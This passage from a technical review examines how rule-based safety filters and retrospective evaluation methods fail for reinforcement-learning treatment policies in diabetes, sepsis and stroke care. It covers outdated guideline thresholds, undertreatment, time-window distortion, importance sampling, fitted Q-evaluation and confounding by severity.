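For the patient with an eGFR of 25, F(s) contains metformin. All 13 actions leave metformin in D(s, a), so no action is feasible until the designers add one that stops a drug. The actions also need to specify which drug they change. "Increase" could mean more metformin or more insulin, and the program can't check a dose change without that information.

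The four sepsis hazards have similar gaps. The excess-fluid hazard applies only after a patient has accumulated more than 10 litres, so a patient with heart failure who has accumulated 4 litres can receive the highest fluid dose without triggering it. Festor and colleagues write that a fully developed system should also cover large amounts of fluid for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

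Designers can look for gaps by running each rule on invented patients, including some who already take the forbidden drug, and having clinicians review every treatment that passes. This won't find dangers nobody thinks to test for, but it would have found the metformin problem.

### Rules that fall behind the guideline

The diabetes program must not start an SGLT2 inhibitor when eGFR is below 45. The cutoff makes sense if the drug is used only to lower blood sugar, because that effect becomes minimal below 45, according to *Current treatment for diabetes*. But trials have since shown that these drugs also protect the kidneys and heart. *The 2026 Guideline on the Management of CKD in diabetes* (de Boer, 2026) cites an analysis of 13 trials with 90,413 participants, in which SGLT2 inhibitors reduced the progression of kidney disease by 37% and cardiovascular deaths by 14%.

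The international kidney guideline organisation KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) has lowered its own threshold accordingly. *Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetes* (2021) summarises its 2020 edition. de Boer, who co-chairs the guideline, lists the current recommendation as unchanged for 2026, so it was already in the 2022 edition:

| Source | SGLT2 inhibitors for people with type 2 diabetes |
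|---|---|
| Diabetes program, 2023 | may not start below an eGFR of 45 |
| KDIGO, 2020 | part of first-line treatment in kidney disease, down to 30 |
| KDIGO, 2022 | recommended in kidney disease at 20 or above |
| KDIGO, 2026 draft | unchanged |

The program's cutoff therefore conflicted with the kidney guideline from the day it was published. KDIGO grades its recommendation 1A, meaning it is strong and based on high-certainty evidence. If the 74-year-old with an eGFR of 38 has chronic kidney disease, the filter withholds a strongly recommended drug, and this counts as a success in the program's compliance score.

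*Four Pillars in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease G4-G5* notes that warnings on drug labels at low eGFR often reflect weaker glucose lowering and a lack of trial patients rather than evidence of harm. The main trials accepted patients with an eGFR as low as 30, 25 or 20, so direct evidence is still limited below 25. Diabetes guidance is also changing, with new advice in the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards on glucose-lowering drugs for people with chronic kidney disease.

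Even if the filter's threshold were lowered from 45 to 20, the policy would probably still not recommend the drug. Clinicians in the Singapore records almost always followed the old rule, starting an SGLT2 inhibitor in only 0.2% of the visits where the rule applied. At that frequency, conservative Q-learning's penalty for rare treatments is roughly 499α. Even with α = 0.1, the lowest value that Nambiar and colleagues tried, the penalty is about 50 points, while the rewards at a single visit range only from −6 to 1. A neural network also learns from similar patients with better kidney function, which may reduce the effect, but the drug lowers those patients' glucose more.

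The reward can also discourage use of the new treatment. It gives a point for an HbA1c at or below 7%, which an SGLT2 inhibitor does little to achieve in these patients. The reward reflects the drug's benefit to the kidneys only if the designers score kidney decline as a complication and follow patients long enough to see it.

When a guideline change permits a treatment, the model therefore needs retraining on records from after clinicians adopted the new advice, and possibly a new reward. Until enough of those records exist, a separate rule can alert the clinician that the guideline recommends the treatment for this patient. A change that forbids a treatment is easier to handle because the filter can enforce it at once, although the Q-values will still be based on the treatment being available later.

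### Which edition of the sepsis guideline?

Zhang and Mi built their sepsis check on the 2021 guideline, and the next edition appeared in 2026. Of its 129 statements, 44 carry over from 2021 and 46 address new questions, according to CHEST Physician. The panel presumably revised the other 39.

Some of the changes would affect a check directly. The Society of Critical Care Medicine now suggests an initial mean arterial pressure of 60–65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or older with septic shock. A check that requires at least 65 for everyone would call for more vasopressor in a 70-year-old with a pressure of 62, even though that pressure is acceptable under the new edition. The patient would risk side effects from the extra drug because the rule was outdated.

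Other changes affect how strictly a rule should apply. A comparison by Guideline Central (2026) shows that the 2021 edition recommended norepinephrine as the first vasopressor over all others, while the 2026 edition only suggests it over vasopressin and angiotensin II. A hard rule against starting with vasopressin is therefore no longer justified. The advice on albumin, a protein solution given as a fluid, has reversed. The 2021 panel weakly favoured it, but the 2026 panel suggests using salt solutions alone, according to *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*. The panel still accepts albumin for some patients, such as those with cirrhosis.

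The remedy is to version rules the way programmers version software. Each rule needs a record of the guideline, edition, recommendation and grade behind it, and the program should log which version it applied to each patient. When a new edition appears, the hospital can run the old and new rules on the same past patients and list every patient whose allowed treatments change, so that clinicians can review the list before the new rules take effect. Researchers should report the edition with any violation rate, since a policy that breaks 0.4% of the 2021 rules could break many more of the 2026 ones.

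### Harm from too little treatment

The four diabetes rules only forbid actions and never require one. A policy that recommended "maintain" at every visit for every patient would never break a rule, even if blood sugar rose for years. Nambiar and colleagues report that clinicians made no change in 51.2% of the visits where HbA1c was above the 7% target, though a higher blood sugar is acceptable for some patients.

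A filter can make undertreatment worse. The four rules remove only actions that start a drug, all of which count as intensifying treatment. The filter can therefore change a recommendation to intensify into one to leave treatment unchanged or reduce it, but never the reverse. For standard conservative Q-learning, the share of recommendations to intensify at visits above the target fell only slightly, from 37.8% to 37.4%. For the version trained on the most repeated examples of rare treatments, it fell from 76.1% to 68.5%. The size of this second drop is uncertain because results varied by about 10 percentage points between data splits. Still, at roughly one in thirteen of these visits, the filter blocked a new drug and the next-best action did not intensify treatment. Some of those patients presumably needed a different drug.

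Festor and colleagues included undertreatment in their sepsis hazards, but only for extreme cases. The hazard for untreated low blood pressure begins below 55 mm Hg, so a patient at 57 could go without fluid or vasopressors for hours and trigger none of the four hazards, despite being 8 mm Hg below the guideline's usual target.

Other omissions concern treatments that the program doesn't control. The Society of Critical Care Medicine recommends immediate antibiotics in septic shock and suggests controlling the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess, ideally within six hours. A program that sets only fluids and vasopressors can follow every dosing rule while the patient is dying of an undrained abscess. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists antibiotic decisions and source control among the factors that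 its patient data may not fully capture.

For a single drug, designers can set a lower limit L(s) as well as an upper limit U(s):

$$L(s) \le d \le U(s)$$

For example, L(s) could be the lowest vasopressor dose likely to work for a patient whose blood pressure has stayed below target despite fluids. If L(s) were set lower than that, a policy could satisfy it with a token dose. If L(s) is higher than U(s), the rules conflict and the program should call a clinician.

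A hard minimum is too strict for a weak recommendation. Forcing 30 mL of fluid per kilogram on everyone with septic shock, for example, would harm some patients with heart failure. A better option is to alert staff when a patient has been outside the target for a set time and nobody has changed the treatment. Researchers could also report an undertreatment rate next to the violation rate, so that a policy can't look safe merely because it does little. Ren and Liao's lactate test is another way to check for undertreatment, and it exposed a policy that reduced treatment as patients got sicker.

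### Exceptions missing from the record

In some patients with bleeding around the brain, arteries in the brain later tighten and restrict blood flow, a complication called vasospasm. Doctors may then use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal so that enough blood reaches the brain. Suppose such a patient also has sepsis, a mean arterial pressure of 100, and a vasopressor dose of 0.7 micrograms per kg per minute. This case matches the hazard for too much vasopressor. A safety check that lowered the dose would be applying its rule correctly, but it could cause a stroke.

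A programmer can write an exception for vasospasm only if the program receives the diagnosis as an input. The decisions that Festor and colleagues counted under this hazard may include both deliberate treatment of this kind and, they suggest, cases where doctors mistakenly left very ill patients on high doses. The records don't distinguish the two, and the retraining penalised both, so the program also learned to avoid treatment that was right for the patient.

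The Society of Critical Care Medicine's sepsis guideline suggests "balanced" fluids, whose salt content is closer to that of blood, over 0.9% saline for most patients, but it suggests saline for those who also have a traumatic brain injury. A program that encodes the general rule but has no record of the injury will recommend the wrong fluid.

Searching doctors' notes can recover some of these facts, but not those that nobody wrote down. The best remedy is to let the clinician override the rule and give a reason, which the program should record. When the same reason keeps appearing, the designers can add a field for it and write an exception. For a few dangerous combinations, the program can ask the clinician before it acts, for example whether there is a reason to keep this patient's pressure high. Overrides do weaken a hard constraint, since a clinician can override it by mistake. An automatic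 pump shouldn't be used for patients likely to need such exceptions if nobody is at the bedside to answer.

### When averaging hides what happened

A rule can be complete, current and right for the patient, and still fail because the data behind the program are wrong. One common source of error is sorting irregular hospital records into fixed time windows. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 did this. Only one of the other seven accounted for uneven gaps between decisions.

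Frost and colleagues first measured the damage in real records from the Boston hospital, using 12,238 intensive care patients who received insulin through a drip. They looked for pairs of events in which staff clearly reacted to a blood sugar reading. In 39,342 pairs, staff raised the insulin rate after a reading above 180 mg/dL, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, staff lowered or stopped the insulin after a reading below 70 mg/dL, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The researchers then sorted the records into windows of one, two, three and four hours.

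The windows reversed cause and effect in over 70% of these pairs. Suppose a patient's blood sugar averages 130 between 9:00 and 10:00. At 10:20 it is 60, and at 10:28 a nurse stops the insulin. With one-hour windows, the program pairs the treatment given between 10:00 and 11:00 with the average reading from the hour before. The low reading becomes part of the next state, so in the processed data, a patient with a healthy blood sugar of 130 had their insulin stopped and then developed low blood sugar. A program trained on enough such cases will learn that stopping insulin leads to low blood sugar.

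This happens whenever the reading and the reaction fall in the same window. If a reading is equally likely at any point in a one-hour window and the reaction follows after the median delay of 14 minutes, the chance that both fall in it is 1 − 14/60, or 77%. With a four-hour window, it is 94%. This calculation is rough because it uses only the median delay, but it shows why wider windows reverse more pairs and why even one hour is too long for insulin.

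Programmers can avoid the reversal by pairing each treatment with readings from the same window, but this creates another error, called *look-ahead bias*. Suppose a patient's pressure falls to 50, a nurse starts norepinephrine, and the pressure soon rises to 75 and stays there. The average for the window might be 72. The program's data then pair a high dose with nearly normal pressure, because most of the readings come from after the drug took effect. The recommended way to prevent this is to use readings from the previous window, as Frost and colleagues did when they found the reversed pairs. The only way to avoid both errors is to keep the original order of events.

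Averaging also hides dangerous readings. If blood sugar is 58 at one point in a window and 190 at another, the average is 124, which is in the normal range. A rule against giving insulin below 70, applied to that average, would allow insulin. Frost and colleagues found that averaging hid many episodes of low and high blood sugar in the hospital records and often merged separate insulin decisions into one.

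### What the distorted data did to the policies

To see how these errors affect treatment, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. They assigned 18 of its virtual patients to training, 6 to choosing settings and 6 to testing, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. A program trained directly in the simulator stood in for the clinician. The researchers stopped its training at about 70–80% of its best performance so that the new policies would have room to improve on it. The program adjusted the insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, and each simulated treatment lasted up to 48 hours.

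The researchers prepared the resulting 10 million steps in several ways. One version kept the original decision times. Another recorded a new decision every 10 minutes, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions. The others averaged the data over two or four hours. The researchers trained three algorithms 50 times each on every version: plain imitation, conservative Q-learning, and implicit Q-learning, another method that stays close to recorded treatments. They then tested the policies in the simulator with irregular decision times.

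The two Q-learning methods did best with the original times, and clearly beat the simulated clinician. Performance fell with the 10-minute version, then further with two-hour and four-hour windows. The four-hour policies all did worse than the simulated clinician, and scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original data. The program could only choose insulin rates between 0 and 0.5 units per minute, so every policy obeyed the dose limit.

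Tests on past records did not reveal the problem. Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's performance from the same processed data used to train it, as most studies do. For the two-hour and four-hour versions, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual performance in the simulator. These policies had learned to exploit patterns that existed only in the averaged data, and the evaluation relied on the same patterns. The estimates for the other two versions were reasonably accurate.

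The 10-minute version failed for a different reason. Its policies were trained as if a dose could always be corrected after 10 minutes, but in the test a dose could run for two hours. They also did worse than expected when they could change the dose every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate over many decisions and eventually bring the patient into states that the policy did not encounter in training.

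Their remedy is to keep the natural times and include the length of each interval in the Bellman update, a method called a *semi-Markov decision process*. The target becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where Δt is the time until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected during that time, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. With 10-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a dose held for an hour has Δt = 6, so the program multiplies the next value by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* shows how to make this change to nearly any offline method that learns Q-values. Designers therefore have little technical reason to use fixed windows.

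The simulation may exaggerate the damage. Its decision times were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. A hospital program also has many more measurements, which could compensate for a blurred one. Frost and colleagues tested only algorithms that don't build a model of the patient. However, the reversed pairs come from real records, not the simulator.

### Shorter windows in sepsis

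Four hours is still the usual window in sepsis research. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients from the Boston hospital. They paired the readings from each window with the treatment given in the next. They trained policies using two ways of estimating what clinicians would normally do. When the estimate was fixed before training, the one-hour and two-hour policies had the best and most stable results overall. The pattern was different when a neural network learned the estimate along with the policy.

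This supports shorter windows, but less strongly than the simulator study, because Sun and Tang could only estimate outcomes from past records. The policies were also hard to compare. Data in four-hour windows didn't show the patient's condition in the second, third and fourth hours, so a one-hour policy tested on that data had to repeat its first dose for the whole window. The test therefore couldn't measure any benefit from reacting faster. Shorter windows also don't remove the reversal, which appears in the insulin records even at one hour, and nurses probably respond to a sudden fall in blood pressure at least as quickly as to high blood sugar.

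Some recent work uses much longer intervals. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses 24-hour intervals and acknowledges that this may miss rapid deterioration and short-lived side effects. A day may be reasonable for deciding whether to give steroids, but a safety rule about blood pressure can't work on that timescale.

Missing entries cause errors at any window length. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that when a treatment is missing from the record, the program underestimates how much the clinician gave. If a patient recovers on norepinephrine that nobody recorded, the program counts this as a recovery without vasopressors, which raises the Q-value of giving none.

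A runtime check that reads the bedside monitor directly avoids the averaging and can stop insulin when blood sugar is 58. But it can't correct the Q-values behind the policy, so the policy will keep proposing doses based on reversed cause and effect, and each of these doses may be within the limits.

### Doses at the edge of a limit

If the estimated benefit of a drug rises with the dose and a rule sets a maximum, the best-scoring policy will choose the maximum, or just below it, for every patient who would otherwise be given more. A runtime check that reduces doses to the nearest permitted amount has the same effect. In the earlier insulin example, such a check cut a proposed dose of 6 units to 3.6, when the limit was 3.67.

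A dose at the limit leaves so little room for error that a small measurement error is enough to cause harm. The check in that example predicted a lowest blood sugar of 250 − 30 × (2 + 3.6) = 82 mg/dL. If the meter read 25 mg/dL too high, the true starting value was 225 and blood sugar would fall to 57, well into the dangerous range. Under the same rule and with the same meter error, a patient who received 2 units because the policy had proposed 2 would fall only to 105.

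Suppose a program gives the largest dose its measurements allow, and the measurements are as likely to be too high as too low. Without a safety margin, about half of these doses will exceed the limit set by the true values. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a margin of 1.64σ reduces this share to 5%.

Measurement error can also let a patient pass a contraindication rule they should fail. Suppose eGFR readings have a standard deviation of 3 around the true value, and all true values near the reading were equally likely before the test. A patient with a reading of 31 passes a rule that bars metformin below 30, but has a 37% chance of a true value below 30. With a reading of 40, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

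The argument that policies will choose actions at the limits of what the rules allow is mathematical, and there is little direct evidence from trained treatment policies. The closest example is Festor and colleagues' retrained version of the AI Clinician. Its shift towards low vasopressor doses could be the minimum needed to avoid a penalty, or a sensible correction of undertreatment. The vasopressor jumps in Jia and colleagues' work fell just inside the penalty threshold, but there is no evidence that the policy learned to seek them out.

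Researchers could test for this by moving the limit slightly and recounting violations. If a maximum dose of 0.65 gives almost no violations and a maximum of 0.60 gives thousands, many doses lie between the two. Festor and colleagues varied their blood pressure thresholds in this way, though only because no clear cutoff exists.

In its sepsis guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine states that holding mean arterial pressure at exactly 65 mm Hg isn't feasible and advises aiming for a range, such as within 5 mm Hg of that target. It also warns that skin sensors for oxygen saturation are less accurate in patients who are in shock or have darker skin, and at readings below 90% or above 97%. Several ventilation programs set their lower limit at a saturation of 88%, where these sensors are less reliable. A policy that keeps patients just above this limit could leave some of them short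 of oxygen, and patients with darker skin would be more likely to get a misleading reading.

A safety margin helps, but it also denies treatment to people who could safely have it. With a standard deviation of 3, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations would raise the metformin cutoff from 30 to about 35. Repeating the test is often better when there is time. Averaging two independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 2.1 and the margin from about 5 to 3.5, so fewer patients lose a drug they could have taken.

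## Testing a constrained policy on past records

Researchers can run a policy on old patient records and count how often it breaks a rule, disagrees with clinicians or leaves a dangerous condition untreated. These counts are exact, apart from errors in the data. Working out how patients would have fared under the policy is much harder, because they received the treatments their clinicians chose. Any survival figure for a new policy is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions. The two usual estimation methods, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, fail in different ways.

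### Weighted importance sampling

This method uses the real outcomes of patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. Patient i gets the weight

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy would give the treatment the patient received, and π_β is the probability that clinicians would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards G_i:

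$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Most treatment policies always choose the same treatment in a given state, so π is either 1 or 0, and a single disagreement between clinician and policy removes the patient from the estimate. Suppose a patient received the recommended treatment at all three decisions, and clinicians gave these treatments to 50%, 80% and 10% of similar patients. The patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.8 × 1/0.1 = 25. The rare third treatment alone multiplies the weight by 10, so a few such patients can dominate the result.

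The method needs the records, the policy and the probabilities that clinicians would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate. It assumes that these estimates are right, that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy would choose, and that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Its results typically have large random errors.

To keep more patients in the estimate, researchers often soften the policy by treating it as if it picks some other treatment in, say, 1% of decisions. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as common practice. The usual version spreads the 1% over all other treatments, including any that the constraints forbid, so the estimate is for a policy that breaks the rules. Designers can avoid this by spreading the 1% over permitted treatments only.

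### How many patients still count

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients who would give a roughly equally reliable estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Three patients with weights of 1, 1 and 10 have an effective sample size of 144/102, or about 1.4.

Suppose a policy matches clinicians in 60% of decisions, and each match is independent of the others. For patients with ten decisions, the chance that all ten match is 0.6¹⁰, so only about 6 in 1,000 still count towards the estimate. For patients with three decisions, 216 in 1,000 do. The estimate therefore mostly describes patients with short stays, who may have recovered quickly or died early.

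In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested a learned policy on the records of 3,855 sepsis patients. On average, only 25 of these patients counted towards the policy's evaluation. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients counted.

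This problem is worse in long-term care. The filtered diabetes policy of Nambiar and colleagues matched doctors' choices at 62.6% of visits, and patients averaged 18 visits. If matches were independent, the policy would match at every visit for about 3 of the roughly 14,000 test patients. The real number is probably higher because agreement tends to cluster in stable patients who continue their treatment, but their records provide little evidence about the policy's other choices. The filtered ventilation policies of den Hengst and colleagues had the same problem.

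### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation learns a new set of Q-values for a policy that stays fixed. The target for each recorded step is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

This target uses the Q-value of the treatment the policy would choose in the next state, whereas Q-learning would use the highest Q-value there. Suppose the treatments in the next state have Q-values of 60, 50 and 20, and a rule forbids the first. The filtered policy chooses the second, so the target is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Once the Q-values have settled, the policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of its choices in the patients' first recorded states.

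The method doesn't need the clinicians' probabilities, and it uses every recorded step, including those of patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's. It assumes that the network can represent the true values and that the records contain enough cases of the recommended treatments. Like importance sampling, it assumes that no important variable is missing from the state. Its typical error is a bias that repeated runs may not reveal, because they can all produce the same wrong estimate.

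Tang and Wiens compared the methods in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true value of 96 policies. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation, 0.74 for weighted importance sampling, and below 0.3 for the Q-values learned during training. A hybrid of fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling, which should in theory combine their strengths, reached only 0.64. Importance sampling gave estimates across almost the whole scale from −1 to 1, even for policies with a true value above 0.

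These conditions were favourable because the 10,000 patients were simulated, received treatments at random and had no missing data. A high rank correlation also means only that the method puts policies in roughly the right order; the values themselves may still be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues describe another method, which builds a model of the patients. It valued a policy at about 70, although preventing every death would have been worth only about 50 at the usual length of stay. Comparing an estimate with the highest possible value is quick and can expose errors this large.

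### Violation rates in the wrong states

A violation rate from old records describes the policy's recommendations in states that the clinicians' treatment produced. Once the policy is in use, its own treatment will lead patients into other states. If d(s) is the share of decision points spent in state s, and v(s) is 1 when the policy breaks a rule there and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$\sum_s d(s)\, v(s)$$

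Testing on past records uses the clinicians' d(s), which is how often each patient state occurred under their treatment. Suppose a policy gives too much fluid in 10% of decisions for patients who have already accumulated more than 10 litres. If 1% of recorded decisions involve such patients, the measured violation rate is 0.1%. If the policy also gives more fluid than the clinicians did earlier on, such patients might make up 5% of decisions once it is in use, and the rate would be 0.5%. Zhao notes more generally that a policy has to remain accurate in the states that patients reach after it has changed their treatment.

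Even with an action filter, unfamiliar states can change how often the filter intervenes and how often it rules out every treatment. Researchers can estimate future violations by running fitted Q-evaluation with the violation count in place of the reward, but this estimate has the same weaknesses as an estimate of survival.

Grouped records may not be enough to evaluate a policy whose rules treat patients in the same group differently. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, for single decisions, researchers can determine a policy's value from summarised records only if the ratio π/π_β for each treatment is the same for all patients merged in the summary. For example, a group may contain patients with an eGFR of 25 and patients with an eGFR of 35, while a filtered policy gives metformin only to those with 35. Even a large number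 of these records can't show how those patients in particular responded.

### Values with different penalties

The values of two policies trained with different penalties are on different scales, as with the original and retrained AI Clinician. Suppose policy A scores 60 for survival alone, has 0.2 violations per patient and loses 30 points for each violation. Its value is 60 − 30 × 0.2 = 54. Policy B scores 58, has 0.3 violations per patient and loses 10 points for each, so its value is 58 − 10 × 0.3 = 55. B appears better, although fewer of its patients survive and it breaks more rules.

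In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Results varied significantly with the evaluation measure and how the problem was defined, and random treatment sometimes beat the trained policies.

### Confounding by severity

Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often. An analysis that doesn't account for how ill they were can therefore make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose a drug reduces deaths in both severe and mild cases:

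| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If severity is missing from the state, a program can use only the bottom row, and the drug appears to cause deaths. Both evaluation methods then give a wrong answer, and adding more records makes that answer more precise without correcting it.

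In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, one form of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. Only patients who had needed neither treatment matched this policy. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) described the same problem in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* and chose not to use off-policy evaluation. A less drastic response is to include a never-treat policy in every comparison. If that policy scores well among critically ill patients, the test is unreliable.

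Some studies avoid these methods and plot mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality is usually lowest where the gap is zero, but this is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for random doses and for no treatment. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses given, so the patients with a big gap were mainly those who had received a lot of treatment because they were very ill.

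Researchers can't prove from the data that no confounder is missing, but they can calculate how much a hidden one would change their estimate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a policy's value in the worst case, given a chosen limit on how far the chances of each next state can differ from the records. In a sepsis simulator, one estimate fell from 0.53 to 0.34 when the limit allowed differences of up to a factor of four.

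### The stroke registry study

In August 2026, Rhee showed how severity can distort an evaluation through the reward, even when severity is in the records. The study used a South Korean registry of about 129,000 stroke patients, and its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a national guideline update in 2018. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning chose treatment early in the hospital stay and again at discharge. Its six options combined anti-clotting drugs with or without a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug).

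A filter enforced four guideline rules. For example, it removed treatment options without an anticoagulant for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. Before filtering, the learned policy had a violation rate of 6%. The filter could not apply two more rules, on liver disease and drug allergies, because the registry lacked the data.

The final reward was based on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The policy appeared to do slightly better than physicians under fitted Q-evaluation, and the gain grew when Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours.

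Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 facts known before treatment. It explained 70% of the variation. The corrected reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, so a patient who had arrived with a mild stroke no longer earned a high reward just for that. Rhee corrected the penalty for early worsening in the same way:

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval |
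|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard, outcome corrected | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| With penalty, only the outcome corrected | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| With penalty, both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

With both corrections, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The gain in one-year outcomes likewise fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. The gains were small even before the corrections. The smallest difference that Rhee counts as clinically important, one point on the Rankin scale, equals 0.167 in these units, and +0.0101 is only 6% of that.

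The *E-value*, a standard check for confounding, had missed the problem because it only concerns factors missing from the data, and severity was recorded and had entered the analysis through the reward. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding, although Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion to calculate it.

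It is less certain why the gain fell. Subtracting a number fixed before treatment shouldn't change the true difference between two policies for the same patients, so the drop suggests that the Q-values had not separated severity from the effect of treatment. This could be due to estimation error or to the policy's state containing fewer facts (421 compared with 743). Each reward also produced its own policy, which may account for part of the drop. Rhee estimates that the correction could remove up to 27% of a real benefit, but allowing for this would raise the gain only from +0.0033 to about +0.0045.

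The study also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could improve stroke care. Over 98% of the state variables barely changed between the two decisions, so a sequential method had little to learn, and most patients already received guideline treatment.

### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these findings into a checklist for similar studies:

| Step | What to check | Result in the stroke study |
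|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on training Q-values if they are at least twice as high | Training Q-values gave gains 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of patients | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
| 3 | Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be | Passed for the largest three-month gain, which later disappeared |
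| 4 | Remove the patient's initial condition from the reward | The gain was no longer distinguishable from zero |
| 5 | Repeat the analysis with methods outside reinforcement learning | An apparent statin benefit shrank by 75–90%, and no treatment significantly reduced repeat strokes |
| 6 | Check whether results hold across subgroups | Larger estimated effects in severe strokes, but only as an idea for a trial |

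Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, including the original AI Clinician study, and none reported the evaluation in step 1. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. It has no step for safety rules, so a policy that breaks them could still pass all six steps.

### What simulators can test

In a simulator, researchers can give the treatment the policy chooses and observe the result, which solves the problem of unfamiliar states. But the result depends on how well the simulator represents patients.

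The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how glucose and insulin move through the body. Frost and colleagues used it to measure the damage from fixed time windows. The simulator suits tests of insulin limits and runtime checks because blood sugar responds within hours and researchers understand the physiology fairly well. They can add a sensor error or a missed meal and count the low readings that follow. But a test over days can't show whether a policy prevents kidney disease years later.

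ICU-Sepsis represents real patients much less closely. It doesn't simulate the effects of rare treatments, so it can't show any benefit from a rule that blocks a rare and dangerous one. Choudhary and colleagues also report that patients under the simulated clinicians' policy stay for 9.2 windows on average, compared with 13.3 in the underlying records. The simulator is still useful for comparing how quickly algorithms learn. A deep Q-network needed about 240,000 simulated patients before its results settled, 14 times the number of real patients whose records were used to build the simulator.

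*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates invented diseases. The program receives data on symptoms but not on the underlying disease state, which is often hidden in medicine too. Extreme symptoms count as adverse events, so researchers can measure safety separately from reward. For each of eight diseases, Hargrave and colleagues generated 131,072 courses of treatment. With this much data, conservative Q-learning and three other methods beat a simulated standard of care. An ordinary deep Q-network earned more reward than implicit Q-learning but caused more adverse events. With the smaller amounts of data typical of healthcare, the advantage over standard care disappeared.

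Hargrave and colleagues also used EpiCare to test the evaluation methods, and found that several common ones predicted the policies' true performance poorly. Tang and Wiens had better results, probably in part because the program had full information about the simulated patients. Real hospital data are closer to EpiCare in this respect. But EpiCare's diseases are randomly generated, so it can't show whether a particular drug dose is safe. *DTR-Bench* (2024) provides four more simulated treatment problems, including drug dosing.

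### The case for testing on records

Despite these problems, testing on past records is worthwhile because it lets researchers reject a bad policy with little effort, before any patient is exposed to it. They often don't need to estimate survival to do this. If a policy gives 848 mL of fluid to a patient whose doctors are removing fluid, or lowers treatment as lactate rises, clinicians can see the fault directly. The counterfactual audits of sepsis policies work this way.

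Zhao describes retrospective performance as an early result rather than a failed version of a clinical trial. It can identify promising treatment patterns and rule out policies that the data don't support. Gottesman and colleagues go further and argue that ignoring past records would be unethical, much like telling a doctor never to learn from colleagues. They also say researchers can't expect to find an excellent treatment in the records if no clinician ever tried it. A policy that fails for lack of matching patients may therefore still be good, but researchers can't confirm that from the records.

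Estimates from past records are more useful for shortlisting policies than for choosing the best one. In Tang and Wiens's experiment, the policy with the highest estimate was not always the best, but the top five usually included the best policy or one nearly as good. Researchers can then examine those five more closely.

### What a sound report should contain

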